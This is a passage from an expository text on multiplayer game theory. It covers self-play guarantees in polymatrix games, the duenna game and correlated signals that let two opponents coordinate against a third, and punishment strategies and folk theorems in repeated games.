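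Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to beat strong human players consistently rather than to find any theoretical solution. The match results are good evidence that they succeeded. But each professional was trying to win money, so the results provide little evidence of how Pluribus would do against five opponents who were willing to lose money to hurt it, or who shared information about their cards.

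### Two-player games on a network

Some of the two-player guarantees still hold in polymatrix games. In these games, each player is a point on a network and plays a separate two-player game with every neighbour, using the same action in all of them. A player's payoff is the sum of the payoffs from these games. These payoffs are separable, so each player's threat value equals their maxmin value.

*Zero-sum Polymatrix Games* (Cai, Candogan and colleagues, 2016) proves that a linear program finds an equilibrium of any polymatrix game in which the players' payoffs add up to zero. The program chooses a mixed strategy and a payoff cap for each player. It minimizes the sum of the caps, subject to the constraint that no action earns a player more than their cap against the others' strategies.

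Each player's cap is at least the payoff from their best reply, which is at least what they actually earn. The payoffs add up to zero, so the caps add up to at least zero. They add up to zero only if every player earns their best-reply payoff, which makes their strategies a Nash equilibrium. Such strategies exist by Nash's theorem, so the program always finds them. The constraints are linear because each term in a player's payoff involves only one neighbour's probabilities. The duenna's payoff contains the product pq, so the same program would not be linear for her game.

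The separate two-player games in a zero-sum polymatrix game do not have to be zero-sum. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, each of several evaders picks an exit, and each inspector checks one exit in her own area. An evader who gets through wins 1, and an inspector wins 1 for every evader she catches. The payoffs of a single evader and inspector do not add to a constant, because the evader may leave through someone else's area. The total for all players equals the number of evaders, so subtracting this number from one player's payoff makes the game zero-sum. Cai and colleagues show that every zero-sum polymatrix game can be rewritten, without changing any player's payoff, so that each two-player game has a constant sum.

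Even in these games, a player's equilibrium payoff need not be unique. In another example, player a always shows heads, while players b and c choose heads or tails. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 to b if they differ. Player b likewise wins 1 from c if their coins match and loses 1 to c if they differ. If c shows heads, b wins 1 from one neighbour and loses 1 to the other, so b gets 0 either way and b's choice only determines whether 1 passes from a to c or from c to a. As long as b shows heads no more than half the time, c has no reason to change. In the equilibrium where b always shows tails, a gets −1 and c gets 1. In the one where b tosses a fair coin, both have an expected payoff of 0.

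Equilibrium strategies need not be maxmin strategies either. Player c can secure 0 by tossing a fair coin, but in every equilibrium c shows heads, which secures only −1. If c tossed a coin, b would show tails to beat a, and c would then do better by showing heads.

Interchangeability fails when three players play matching pennies in a circle. Player a wins 1 from b if their coins match and loses 1 to b otherwise, and the same rule applies to b against c and to c against a. All heads and all tails are both equilibria, with payoffs of 0 for everyone. If a shows tails while b and c show heads, each player is following one of these equilibria, but b gets 2 and c gets −2.

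The computational advantage also depends on conflict between neighbours. Hollender, Maystre and Nagarajan (2024) show in *The Complexity of Two-Team Polymatrix Games with Independent Adversaries* that finding an equilibrium becomes hard again when some neighbours have a common interest, even if the players form only two opposing teams.

### When self-play is safe

Strategies learned in self-play can depend on each other in ways that disappear against new opponents. Learning algorithms like the one behind Pluribus generally lead to a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a distribution over the players' joint actions in which no player would gain, on average, by committing to a fixed action instead.

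In one such distribution for the duenna game, the lovers share a coin and the duenna tosses her own. She wins half the time, less often than in any Nash equilibrium. If each lover then plays with a new partner who learned separately, the partners' coin tosses are independent, and they meet without the duenna only a quarter of the time.

MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, study when a strategy learned in self-play will perform well against new opponents. They define its vulnerability as the amount by which its payoff can fall when new opponents, who cannot correlate their play, choose the strategies that hurt it most. Cai and colleagues proved that in zero-sum polymatrix games, if each player independently plays their own part of a coarse correlated equilibrium, the result is a Nash equilibrium, but the strategies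 can still be vulnerable.

In MacQueen and Wright's three-player example, players 1 and 2 each attack either player 0 or each other, while player 0 either relaxes or defends. Player 0 loses β to each attacker when relaxed and nothing when defending. If only one of players 1 and 2 attacks player 0, that player loses β to the other. It is an equilibrium for player 0 to relax while players 1 and 2 attack each other, and everyone then gets 0. If player 1 alone attacked player 0 instead, player 1 would win β from player 0 and lose β to player 2, for a total of 0. The same holds for player 2. If both attack player 0, player 0 loses 2β, although defending would have secured 0. This can happen without players 1 and 2 colluding or making a sacrifice, because each was already indifferent between the two attacks at the equilibrium.

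The equilibrium is fragile because it is not an equilibrium of the separate two-player games. In the game between players 0 and 1 alone, player 1 would gain by attacking a relaxed player 0, and only the danger from player 2 cancels out that gain. MacQueen and Wright measure this fragility by the most that any player could gain by changing strategy in one of the two-player games, ignoring the others. If that gain is at most γ in every equilibrium, a strategy learned in self-play has a vulnerability of at most γ times the number of the player's neighbours. In the example, γ is β and player 0 has two neighbours, so the bound is 2β, which is exactly what player 0 can lose.

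Most games are not polymatrix, but some are close. If every payoff in an n-player game is within δ of its counterpart in a zero-sum polymatrix game, and approximate equilibria of that polymatrix game have gaps of at most γ, the vulnerability is at most (n − 1)γ + 2δ. A game can also be closer to polymatrix when players avoid poor strategies. MacQueen and Wright describe a card game in which a player with a bad card wins the pot only if two players with good cards both fold. That payoff depends on the two players' actions jointly, as the duenna's does, so the game has no polymatrix form. But folding a good card is never worthwhile, and removing that option makes the game exactly polymatrix.

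MacQueen and Wright tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, which uses eight cards and two rounds of betting. For the strategies that self-play reached in 30 runs, the game was close to a polymatrix game, with δ averaging 0.009 and γ averaging 0.004. The resulting bounds were on average 2.5 times the vulnerability they measured. Both δ and γ were much higher in a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players who learn separately develop incompatible conventions.

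They conjecture that Pluribus succeeded for the same reason, because good players of Texas hold'em stay in a part of the game that is close to polymatrix. The game is too large for them to check this directly. The Leduc result makes the conjecture plausible, but each strategy in that experiment faced only other strategies from self-play, not opponents chosen to do as much damage as possible. Low vulnerability of this kind does not protect a player from opponents who collude.

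### Equilibria that resist coalitions

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone, but in MacQueen and Wright's example players 1 and 2 gain β each if they change together. In 1959 Robert Aumann proposed a stricter standard, the strong Nash equilibrium, in which no group of players can all gain by changing their strategies together. The example has such an equilibrium, in which player 0 defends while players 1 and 2 attack each other. All three still get 0, and no group can do better. The stricter standard therefore selects the equilibrium in which player 0 plays a maxmin strategy.

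Many games, however, have no strong equilibrium. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium Beyond Unilateral Deviation*, show this with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| **Player 1: defect** | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting is always better for each player alone, so no plan in which anyone cooperates is stable. But both players would do better if they both cooperated than if they both defected. Letting the players correlate their choices does not help.

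Their alternative always exists. It is a correlated strategy of all the players that minimizes the most any coalition could gain per member by switching to a fixed joint action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this largest gain is 0.4 if both players cooperate, and also 0.4 if both defect. The best strategy picks one player at random to defect while the other cooperates, which gives each an expected payoff of 0.5. A player who switched to always defecting would expect 0.6, as would each player if both switched to always cooperating, so the largest gain is 0.1.

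The same calculation works for the duenna game if only the two lovers can form a coalition. When all three players toss separate coins, which is the Nash equilibrium, the lovers can raise their chance of meeting from 1/4 to 1/2 by both going to the bridge, a gain of 1/4 each. If the lovers share a secret coin and the duenna tosses her own, neither the lovers together nor any player alone can gain by deviating, and the duenna gets her maxmin value of 1/2.

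When the smallest possible gain is above zero, this solution is less unstable than the alternatives but still not an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player would still rather defect. The measure averages gains over a coalition's members, so it counts plans in which one member gains and another loses. Counting these plans makes sense only if the members can compensate each other. The strategy is hard to compute in general, but Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar give an efficient algorithm for games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few other players and the network of these dependencies is close to a tree.

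## Which shared signals let two opponents coordinate

The lovers hold the duenna to 1/2 if they share a fair coin that she cannot see, and to 3/4 if they share no signal. In a game played once, the coin has to come from outside the game, and real sources are rarely perfect. The duenna may glimpse the coin, the lovers may not see it the same way, or the coin may nearly always land on the same side. Some of these defects make the source useless, while others only make it less useful.

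### Correlation devices

The idea of basing strategies on outside events that players observe in common goes back to Aumann's *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (1974). A correlation device picks a state at random and shows each player something about it. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* formally defines the device as a list of random variables, one per player, all on the same set of states. Each player chooses an action based on what they have seen.

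The players' observations can depend on each other without being identical, as Aumann (1987) points out in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*. In an example from the 1974 paper, which Forges and Ray (2024) review in *"Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies": Back to the roots*, a device picks A, B or C with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether it picked A, and player 2 learns only whether it picked C. In Aumann's two-player game, this device gives each player 5, more than any Nash equilibrium gives both of them. The lovers could use the same device. The first goes to the bridge on A and otherwise to the cottage, and the second goes to the cottage on C and otherwise to the bridge. They are both at the bridge on A, both at the cottage on C, and apart on B. Wherever the duenna goes, they meet with probability 1/3, so she gets 2/3 instead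 of 3/4.

### Public and private coins

Suppose the lovers' only common signal is a church bell that rings with probability 1/2, and the duenna hears it too. If they both go to the bridge when it rings and to the cottage when it doesn't, she can follow the same rule and always win. No other use of the bell helps them, because their actions are independent given what she knows. Her best reply therefore earns her at least 3/4 whether the bell rings or not.

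An ordinary mixed strategy requires what Aumann's 1974 framework calls a secret event. As Forges and Ray explain, an event is secret to a player if that player observes it and it is independent of everything the others know, even if they pool their information. A private coin toss is one example. The lovers instead need an event that they both observe and that is independent of what the duenna knows.

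A public announcement can help opponents coordinate if they already hold private information. *One Shot Public Mediated Talk* studies devices in which each player uses a private input to decode a public message. Suppose each lover tosses a separate coin and privately tells a go-between the result, and the go-between announces to everyone whether the two coins match. Each lover can then work out the other's coin, while the duenna learns whether the coins match but not how either landed. If both lovers go where the first lover's coin directs, they always end up in the same place, the duenna cannot predict where, and her payoff falls to 1/2.

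The result depends on the lovers hearing the announcement. If the go-between told only the duenna whether the coins matched, each lover would have only a separate coin, and the duenna could ignore the announcement and still get 3/4.

### Signals that agree only some of the time

Now suppose the duenna sees nothing, and each lover has a fair binary signal, heads or tails, but the two signals agree with probability only 0.7, so both show heads with probability 0.35 and both show tails with probability 0.35. If the lovers go to the bridge on heads and to the cottage on tails, they meet without the duenna with probability 0.35 wherever she goes, and she gets 0.65.

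They cannot do better with these signals. Let x and y be the overall probabilities with which the lovers go to the bridge. The probability that both are there is xy plus a term for the dependence between their signals, and the probability that both are at the cottage is (1 − x)(1 − y) plus the same term. The smaller of the two products is at most 1/4, and the extra term is at most 0.1. The lovers reach both limits by following their signals. If fair signals agree with probability a, where a is at least 1/2, the lovers meet with probability a/2. If the signals usually disagree, one lover does the opposite of their signal.

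Gossner and Hörner prove that in this game, if the target has no signal, the lovers can meet with probability above 1/4 if and only if their signals are not independent. The "only if" direction is immediate, since lovers who act on independent signals still play independent strategies.

For the other direction, the signals may have many values with uneven probabilities. The lovers pick one value of each signal so that the two values occur together more or less often than they would by chance, and each lover treats all the other values as one. If the chosen pair is rarer than chance, one lover reverses the meaning of their signal. Each lover then adds private randomisation to go to the bridge exactly half the time. This weakens the dependence but need not remove it, so both are at the bridge with probability above 1/4. Since each lover is there half the time, both are at the cottage as often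 as both are at the bridge, and the duenna does equally well at either place.

Suppose both lovers can see a light in a distant window, which appears on one night in a hundred and which the duenna cannot see. On those nights both go to the bridge. On all other nights each goes there with probability 49/99, so each lover's overall probability of going to the bridge is 1/2. Both are then at the bridge with probability 0.01 + 0.99 × (49/99)², which is 25/99, and both are at the cottage with probability 0.99 × (50/99)², which is also 25/99. They meet with probability about 0.2525 instead of 0.25. If the light appears with probability ε, no higher than 1/2, the same method gives 1/(4(1 − ε)), which rises to 1/2 when ε is 1/2. A rare signal therefore helps only slightly in a single play.

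The lemma is specific to the duenna game, and Gossner and Hörner warn against treating that game as a test for all the others. Consider a variant in which the duenna gets only 1/2 for catching the lovers together, though she still gets 1 if they are apart and 0 if they meet without her:

| | Both lovers at the bridge | Both lovers at the cottage | Lovers in different places |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Duenna: bridge** | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
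| **Duenna: cottage** | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

If the two lovers choose where to go by separate coin tosses, their opponent gets 5/8. Without shared signals, they do better by always going to the same place, where she catches them and gets 1/2, which is her threat value. A shared coin toss that she can't see would hold her to 1/4. If the lovers instead follow fair signals that agree with probability 0.6, they are apart 40% of the time and she gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.55, which is more than the 1/2 she gets without signals. Because she gains so much when they are apart, such signals help the lovers only if they agree more than two-thirds of the time. At 0.7, she gets 0.475.

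### When the target sees part of the signal

If the lovers in the original game share a fair coin, the duenna may sometimes be able to make out how it landed. When she reads it correctly with probability 0.6 and the lovers follow it, she goes where her reading indicates and wins with probability 0.6, well below the 3/4 she gets when they toss separate coins. When she reads it correctly with probability 0.8, following it would let her win with probability 0.8, so the lovers do better to toss separate coins. The shared coin helps them in this game only if her reading is correct less than three-quarters of the time. At higher accuracies, following it partially doesn't help either.

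In the variant, however, a shared coin helps the lovers unless she reads it perfectly. Without a coin, they can do no better than to let her catch them every time, which gives her a payoff of 1/2. If they follow the coin and she reads it correctly with probability 0.8, she catches them 80% of the time and gets 0.4. If that probability is 0.99, she gets 0.495.

*Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) models leaks like this in repeated play, where one player's random source produces a sequence of values and the other player observes a related sequence. For games played once, the two examples show that the same leaky coin can be worthless to the opponents in one game and valuable in another, so no single game can show whether a set of signals is harmless.

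### The blurring condition

Gossner and Hörner determine which signals leave the target with the threat value, whatever the game's payoffs are.

The target keeps the threat value in two simple cases. If the opponents' signals are independent given the target's signal, the target sees their actions as independent, as with the church bell. If the opponents' signals are independent overall, the target can ignore its own signal, as the duenna can when only she learns whether the lovers' coins match. The general condition covers both cases and many others. The target keeps the threat value in every finite game if and only if it can blur its own signal so that, given the blurred signal, the opponents' signals are independent. To blur its signal, the target replaces it with a random one whose probabilities depend only on the original, then forgets the original. Gossner and Hörner call this a garbling.

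Their example has two signals for each player. Say that the duenna sees red or green, each with probability 1/2, and that each lover sees heads or tails. The table gives the probabilities of the lovers' pairs of signals, with the first lover's signal first:

| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Given red** | 2/9 | 0 | 5/9 | 2/9 |
| **Given green** | 2/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 2/9 |

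Neither row is a product of two separate distributions, because a product can contain a zero only if some signal never occurs. Ignoring her signal would not protect the duenna either. The lovers' signals differ with probability 5/9 overall, so if one lover reversed the signal, they would meet with probability 5/18. A duenna who ignored her colour would then get 13/18, which is less than 3/4.

Now let her blur the colour. When she sees red, she writes down "red" with probability 1/5 and "green" with probability 4/5. When she sees green, she writes "green" with probability 1/5 and "red" with probability 4/5. Since red and green are equally likely, a note that reads "red" comes from a true red with probability 1/5. The probability of heads for the first lover and tails for the second, given this note, is therefore 1/5 × 0 + 4/5 × 5/9 = 4/9. The other three pairs follow in the same way:

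| | Heads, heads | Heads, tails | Tails, heads | Tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Given the note "red"** | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| **Given the note "green"** | 2/9 | 1/9 | 4/9 | 2/9 |

Each row is a product distribution. Given "red", the first lover has heads with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so both have heads with probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, and the first has heads and the second tails with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. Given "green", the lovers' probabilities are swapped. A duenna who acts on the note alone therefore faces independent lovers, and her best reply earns at least the threat value. The same holds in any game where the opponents act independently given the signal the player sees.

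The duenna would not throw information away like this in practice. If the first lover goes to the bridge on heads and the second goes there on tails, she knows from her true colour exactly where they cannot be together, and she always wins. With only the note, she would win with probability 8/9. The blurring serves to prove a guarantee. She can achieve anything with the original signal that she can achieve with the blurred one, because she could blur it herself.

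1/5 and 4/5 are the only probabilities of red at which the lovers' signals look independent to the duenna. If she puts probability w on red, her distribution over their signals is a weighted average of the two rows of the first table, and this is a product only if w(1 − w) = 4/25. Blurring can move her to those two probabilities only if her starting probability of red lies between them, and Gossner and Hörner note that the condition holds in this range. If red came up 90% of the time, no blurring would work, and in some game the opponents could use these signals against her.

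The leaky coin fails the condition at every accuracy below 1. Whatever the duenna's reading, the lovers' signals match, and both heads and both tails have positive probability. The signals would be independent only if one of these probabilities were zero, and averaging such distributions never makes either zero.

### Why the condition is exact

The first half of the proof generalises the argument for the blurred note. Suppose a blurring makes the opponents' signals independent. Each opponent's action depends only on that opponent's signal and private randomisation, so given the blurred signal their actions are independent too. For each value of the blurred signal, the target has a reply that earns at least the threat value, so it earns at least that on average. The opponents can hold the target to the threat value by ignoring their signals, so the target's payoff with the signals equals the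 threat value.

The second half of the proof must show that for any signals that fail the condition, there is a game in which the target gets less than the threat value. A signal gives the target a belief, which is a probability distribution over the opponents' signals. Before the signal arrives, the target could end up with any of a range of beliefs, each with some probability, and blurring averages these into less informative ones. David Blackwell proved that one range of beliefs can be blurred into another exactly when every convex function has at least as high an average over the first range as over the second. So if no blurring leads to independent beliefs, then for every range of independent beliefs, some convex function has a higher average over that range than over the target's actual beliefs.

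These functions may differ from one range to the next. Gossner and Hörner get a single function that works for every range by applying the minimax theorem to an imaginary two-player game, in which one player picks a range of independent beliefs and the other picks a convex function. They then add a constant to make the function positive at every independent belief and negative on average over the target's actual beliefs.

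The last step is to turn the function into a payoff table. The target's best-reply payoff is the largest of several linear functions of its belief, one for each of its actions. Conversely, one can approximate the convex function from below by finitely many linear functions and make each of them an action of the target. Each opponent, as its action, names one of the possible values of its own signal. If the opponents choose independently, the target always has an action with a positive payoff, so the threat value is positive. If they name the signals they have received, the target's best replies earn less than zero on average.

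The game is constructed to fit the signals, and its payoffs may not resemble those of any game people would play. Signals that fail the condition are therefore dangerous in some game, but not necessarily in the one being studied. For the leaky coin, the variant of the duenna game is a simple example of a game where the signal is dangerous.

### What the opponents need to know

The opponents mainly need a secret, but it can be weaker than a shared coin toss hidden from the target. Their signals must depend on each other in a way that the target cannot remove by blurring its own signal, and the payoffs must let them gain from that dependence. They don't need a randomising device. Aumann stresses in the 1987 paper that each player may choose a definite action, with the probabilities describing only the other players' uncertainty. For example, the lovers could go by whether it rained on the day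 they met, if the duenna doesn't know and thinks rain and no rain equally likely.

The lovers must also agree on a code. If each privately tossed a coin to decide whether "rain" meant the bridge or the cottage, their destinations would be independent and the shared memory would be useless. The duenna may know the code, because the threat value and the correlated threat value both assume that the target knows the opponents' strategies, but she must not know whether it rained.

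The third requirement, simultaneous moves, is also about information. It requires only that the target choose before learning what either opponent has done. If the duenna saw the first lover arrive at the bridge, she would go there and win, even if the lovers had kept the coin secret.

The signal doesn't have to tell the opponents anything about the game, as a report of where the duenna is heading would. *Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) shows that in games between two teams with a saddle point, randomness unrelated to the state of the world benefits neither team, but a common signal that depends on the state can still help. A saddle point is a pair of team strategies from which neither team gains by changing strategy, even if all its members change together. The duenna game has no saddle point if the lovers must randomise separately,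 which is why a shared coin flip can help them.

A shared signal, however well hidden, does not give the opponents a reason to act on it. The lovers have a reason to follow theirs because they both want to meet. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player picked by a coin to cooperate would still rather defect.

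## Punishment in repeated games

A player who would defect in a single play may cooperate if the others can respond later. How much cooperation this can produce depends partly on how low the others can keep the payoff of a player who breaks an agreement, so the difference between the threat value and the maxmin value matters in practice.

### The folk theorem

Suppose the same players play the same game in every period, with no known last period, and everyone sees all past actions. Each player has a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, so a payoff in the next period is worth δ times the same payoff now. Benoît and Krishna (1996) point out in *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* that δ can also stand for the probability that there will be a next period. Multiplying a player's discounted total by 1 − δ gives an average payoff, which equals v if the player gets v in every period.

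The players can enforce an agreement in three steps:

1. They agree on a path of play, which lists everyone's actions in each period.
2. They follow the path as long as nobody deviates from it. A player who deviates alone gains for one period.
3. From the next period on, the others hold the deviator to the threat value forever.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma from earlier sections, each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, and a player who defects alone gets 1. Suppose they agree to cooperate in every period, and to defect forever once either player defects. A player who defects gets 1 once and 0.2 in every later period, a discounted average of (1 − δ) × 1 + δ × 0.2. This is at most 0.6 if δ is at least 1/2, so players at least this patient have no reason to defect.

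The folk theorem generalises the example. It applies to any combination of payoffs that the players can reach by playing the cells of the table in some proportion and that gives every player more than their threat value. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that, for any such combination, the repeated game has a Nash equilibrium with these average payoffs if the players are patient enough. Borgs and colleagues say the theorem got its name because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it. They also show that the punishing strategies can be hard to compute with three or more players, but the theorem only needs them to exist.

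### What a lower punishment payoff buys

Let v be a player's average payoff from the agreement, d the payoff in the period of the deviation, and p the punishment payoff. If the agreement pays v in every period, keeping to it is worthwhile when v ≥ (1 − δ)d + δp, or

δ ≥ (d − v)/(d − p).

A lower punishment payoff p reduces the patience the agreement requires. It also allows agreements that give the player a lower payoff v, since no agreement can last if v is below p.

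The duenna and the lovers can show both effects if they meet every day. Let the duenna have a third option, staying at home, which pays her nothing in itself. The lovers offer her a bargain. Each morning they leave her a gift worth g and split its cost equally, and she stays at home while they meet on the bridge. If she takes the gift and goes to the bridge anyway, she gets 1 + g that day. After that, the gifts stop and she gets only p. She keeps the bargain if

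g ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + g) + δp, which means δ ≥ 1/(1 + g − p).

The table gives the lowest discount factor at which the bargain holds:

| Daily gift | Lovers toss separate coins (p = 3/4) | Lovers share a secret coin (p = 1/2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | never holds | 0.91 |

Each lover's payoff is 1 minus half the gift, so a gift of 0.8 leaves them 0.6 each. This is more than the 1/4 or 1/2 they would get if the duenna went back to chaperoning them, so neither wants to withhold their half. A secret coin would let them keep her at home with a smaller gift, or with the same gift if she were less patient.

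### Why the floor is the threat value

Without such a coin from outside the game, the lovers cannot use their past meetings as one if everyone observes all past actions. Gossner and Hörner explain that all the players then have the same information at every point, so the opponents' next actions are independent given what the target knows.

After any history of play, the duenna can work out the probability that each lover goes to the bridge, because she knows their strategies and has seen the same history. Her best reply earns her at least 3/4 each day, so her average payoff is at least 3/4 whatever the discount factor.

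The lovers gain nothing by replacing daily coin tosses with long private plans. Suppose each separately draws a plan for the whole year before the first day. The duenna learns something about each lover's plan from where that lover has gone. But the probability of any history is a product of one factor for each lover's plan, so the plans remain independent given what she has seen. To her, it is as if the lovers were tossing separate coins each day, with probabilities that depend on the past. Public announcements do not help either, for the same reason that the church bell does not.

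Fudenberg and Maskin acknowledge in a footnote that, in games with three or more players, the others could push one player's payoff lower with a randomising device that the player cannot see. They exclude such devices, following the rest of the literature. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) still defines each player's minimum payoff by minimising over the opponents' independent strategies. This is harmless if no outside device exists and everyone sees everything, but imperfect monitoring can give the opponents shared information that the target lacks.

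### Giving the punishers a reason to punish

The threat value does not depend on the payoffs that the punishers receive while punishing. The basic folk theorem does not take these payoffs into account either, because a Nash equilibrium only requires each player's strategy to be best given that the others would carry out their threats, which they never have to do if nobody deviates. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter because it requires the strategies to form an equilibrium after every history, including histories that the agreed play would never produce.

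The simplest credible threat is to switch permanently to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, an idea that Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman. It is credible because no player gains by deviating from it alone. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the three coin tosses in the duenna game are both such equilibria, and both hold the target to the threat value. In many games, however, every one-shot equilibrium gives the target more than the threat value, so this method cannot support all the payoffs in the folk theorem.

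Another method is to punish a deviator only long enough to cancel the gain, and to punish anyone who refuses to take part. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's two-player examples, a player can hold the other to 0 only by accepting −2 in each period. Suppose the agreement pays each player an average of 0.1 and a deviation gains 1. The punishment must then last at least ten periods. Ignoring discounting, a punisher will accept ten periods at −2 only if refusing would bring more than 200 periods of punishment. Whoever carried out that punishment would in turn need to face a threat of more than 4,000 periods. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, proved that such a chain works if players do not discount the future at all. It fails with any fixed discount factor below 1, because even an endless punishment then causes only a limited discounted loss.

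Two players can avoid the chain by punishing each other at the same time for a fixed number of periods and then returning to the agreement. If either deviates during the punishment, it starts again. With three players this may be impossible, because the strategies that hold one player to the threat value may not hold the others to theirs. Fudenberg and Maskin therefore reward the punishers:

- **Phase A.** Everyone follows the agreed path. If player j deviates, play moves to phase B.
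- **Phase B.** The others hold j to the threat value for long enough to cancel the gain from the deviation.
- **Phase C.** From then on, everyone follows a new path that pays j less than the original agreement did. Every other player gets a bonus ε per period compared with what they would get if they were the one being punished.

If any player k deviates in phase B or C, phase B starts again with k as the target.

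A punisher who refuses to punish therefore loses the bonus forever. A bonus of 0.05 in every period from now on has a present value of 5 if δ is 0.99 and 50 if δ is 0.999. The loss from punishing lasts a fixed number of periods, so it is bounded, and the bonus outweighs it if the players are patient enough. The target does not deviate during phase B either, because doing so earns at most the threat value and delays the better payoffs of phase C.

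The construction requires that the players can raise the others' payoffs without raising j's. Fudenberg and Maskin ensure this by assuming that the set of reachable payoffs has as many dimensions as there are players. No zero-sum game satisfies this assumption, because the payoffs always add up to zero. With three players, for example, they all lie in a plane. Abreu, Dutta and Smith (1994), in *The Folk Theorem for Repeated Games*, showed that it is enough for no two players to have equivalent utilities. Two players have equivalent utilities if one's payoff is always a fixed positive multiple of the other's plus a constant, so that they rank all lotteries over outcomes the same way. Many zero-sum games with three players meet this weaker condition. Abreu and colleagues also report a small error in the original construction, which Peter Sorensen pointed out to them, and suggest a repair. The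 construction assumed that the agreed payoffs never lie on the lower boundary of the reachable set.

Punishers who have to randomise raise a further problem, because the other players see their actions but not their probabilities. If a punisher is supposed to mix two actions and one earns 0.3 more than the other in that period, the punisher would always choose the higher-paying action, and the target could exploit this. Fudenberg and Maskin solve the problem by lowering the punisher's later payoffs whenever the punisher plays that action, by just enough to make the punisher indifferent between the two. If the reduction starts in the next period and lasts forever, it has to be about 0.003 per period at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.006 at 0.98.

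The right compensation therefore depends on the exact discount factor, and players seldom know each other's. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that remain an equilibrium for every sufficiently high discount factor. Compensation cannot make punishers indifferent at all these discount factors, so their payoffs within the period must make them indifferent between the actions they mix. This rules out some punishments and can raise the floor above the threat value. The duenna's floor stays at 3/4 because, when all three players toss fair coins, each lover has the same expected payoff at the bridge and at the cottage.

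### When everyone shares the punishment

Fudenberg and Maskin's example shows why some condition on the players' interests is necessary. Three players each choose heads or tails. Each gets 1 if all three choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The threat value is 0, since two opponents who choose different sides leave the target with 0 whatever the target does. The maxmin value is also 0, so a secret coin would not help the opponents. By the basic folk theorem, sufficiently patient players have Nash equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to 0. But no subgame-perfect equilibrium has average payoffs below 1/4.

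The proof starts with a single period. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which the three players choose heads. At least two of these numbers are on the same side of 1/2. If a and b are both at least 1/2, the third player can choose heads and get ab, which is at least 1/4. If both are at most 1/2, the third player can choose tails and get (1 − a)(1 − b), which is also at least 1/4. The same holds for any other pair. So whatever the plan for a period, some player can get at least 1/4 by choosing the better of heads and tails.

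Now let L be the greatest lower bound on the payoffs of subgame-perfect equilibria, and consider an equilibrium that pays e. In the first period, some player can take an immediate payoff of at least 1/4. Whatever follows this deviation is again a subgame-perfect equilibrium, so it pays at least L. Since the deviation must not be profitable,

e ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δL.

Some equilibria have e arbitrarily close to L, so L ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δL, which gives L ≥ 1/4. If all three players toss a fair coin in every period, each gets an average payoff of 1/4 and none can gain by deviating. The lowest equilibrium payoff is therefore exactly 1/4, however patient the players are.

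The common payoff matters because every player gets e, including the one with the profitable deviation. If the players' payoffs could vary independently, the others could give that player enough to remove the incentive to deviate while someone else was punished. Here, any reward for a punisher would reward the deviator equally.

Wen (1994), in *The "Folk Theorem" for Repeated Games with Complete Information*, corrected the floor for games in which some players have equivalent utilities. Let N(i) be the group consisting of player i and everyone whose utility is equivalent to i's. Wen's effective minmax value for player i is

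min over a of max over k in N(i) of max over aₖ′ of uᵢ(aₖ′, a₋ₖ).

Here a is a set of independent strategies for all the players, and a₋ₖ is a without player k's strategy. Only one player k from the group at a time can replace their strategy, with aₖ′. The punishers choose strategies to make i's payoff as low as possible even after the replacement that raises it most. For the ordinary threat value, only i can reply. In the heads-or-tails game, all three players belong to the same group, and the effective minmax value is 1/4 by the argument about a, b and c.

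According to Benoît and Krishna, Wen proved that no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than this value, and that the correction makes no difference with two players or when no two players have equivalent utilities. Patient players can sustain every reachable combination of payoffs above it. *A Folk Theorem for Repeated Sequential Games* (Wen, 2002) extended the result to games in which players need not move at the same time.

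The lovers' floor remains 0 under Wen's formula, which could have raised it because they have identical payoffs. When all three players are at the bridge, neither lover can get more than 0 by moving alone. The duenna shares her interests with nobody, so her floor remains 3/4.

### Groups that deviate together

All these equilibria rule out only deviations by a single player. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) studies plans that no group wants to abandon. A group abandons the plan for a period if all its members gain, taking into account how play will continue afterwards. Its members can coordinate their current actions but cannot commit to future ones.

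Their first example has three people who choose roommates each month. Only two can share, and each prefers sharing to being left out:

| | With Ann | With Bella | With Carol | Alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann's payoff** | – | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Bella's payoff** | 2 | – | 3 | 1 |
| **Carol's payoff** | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |

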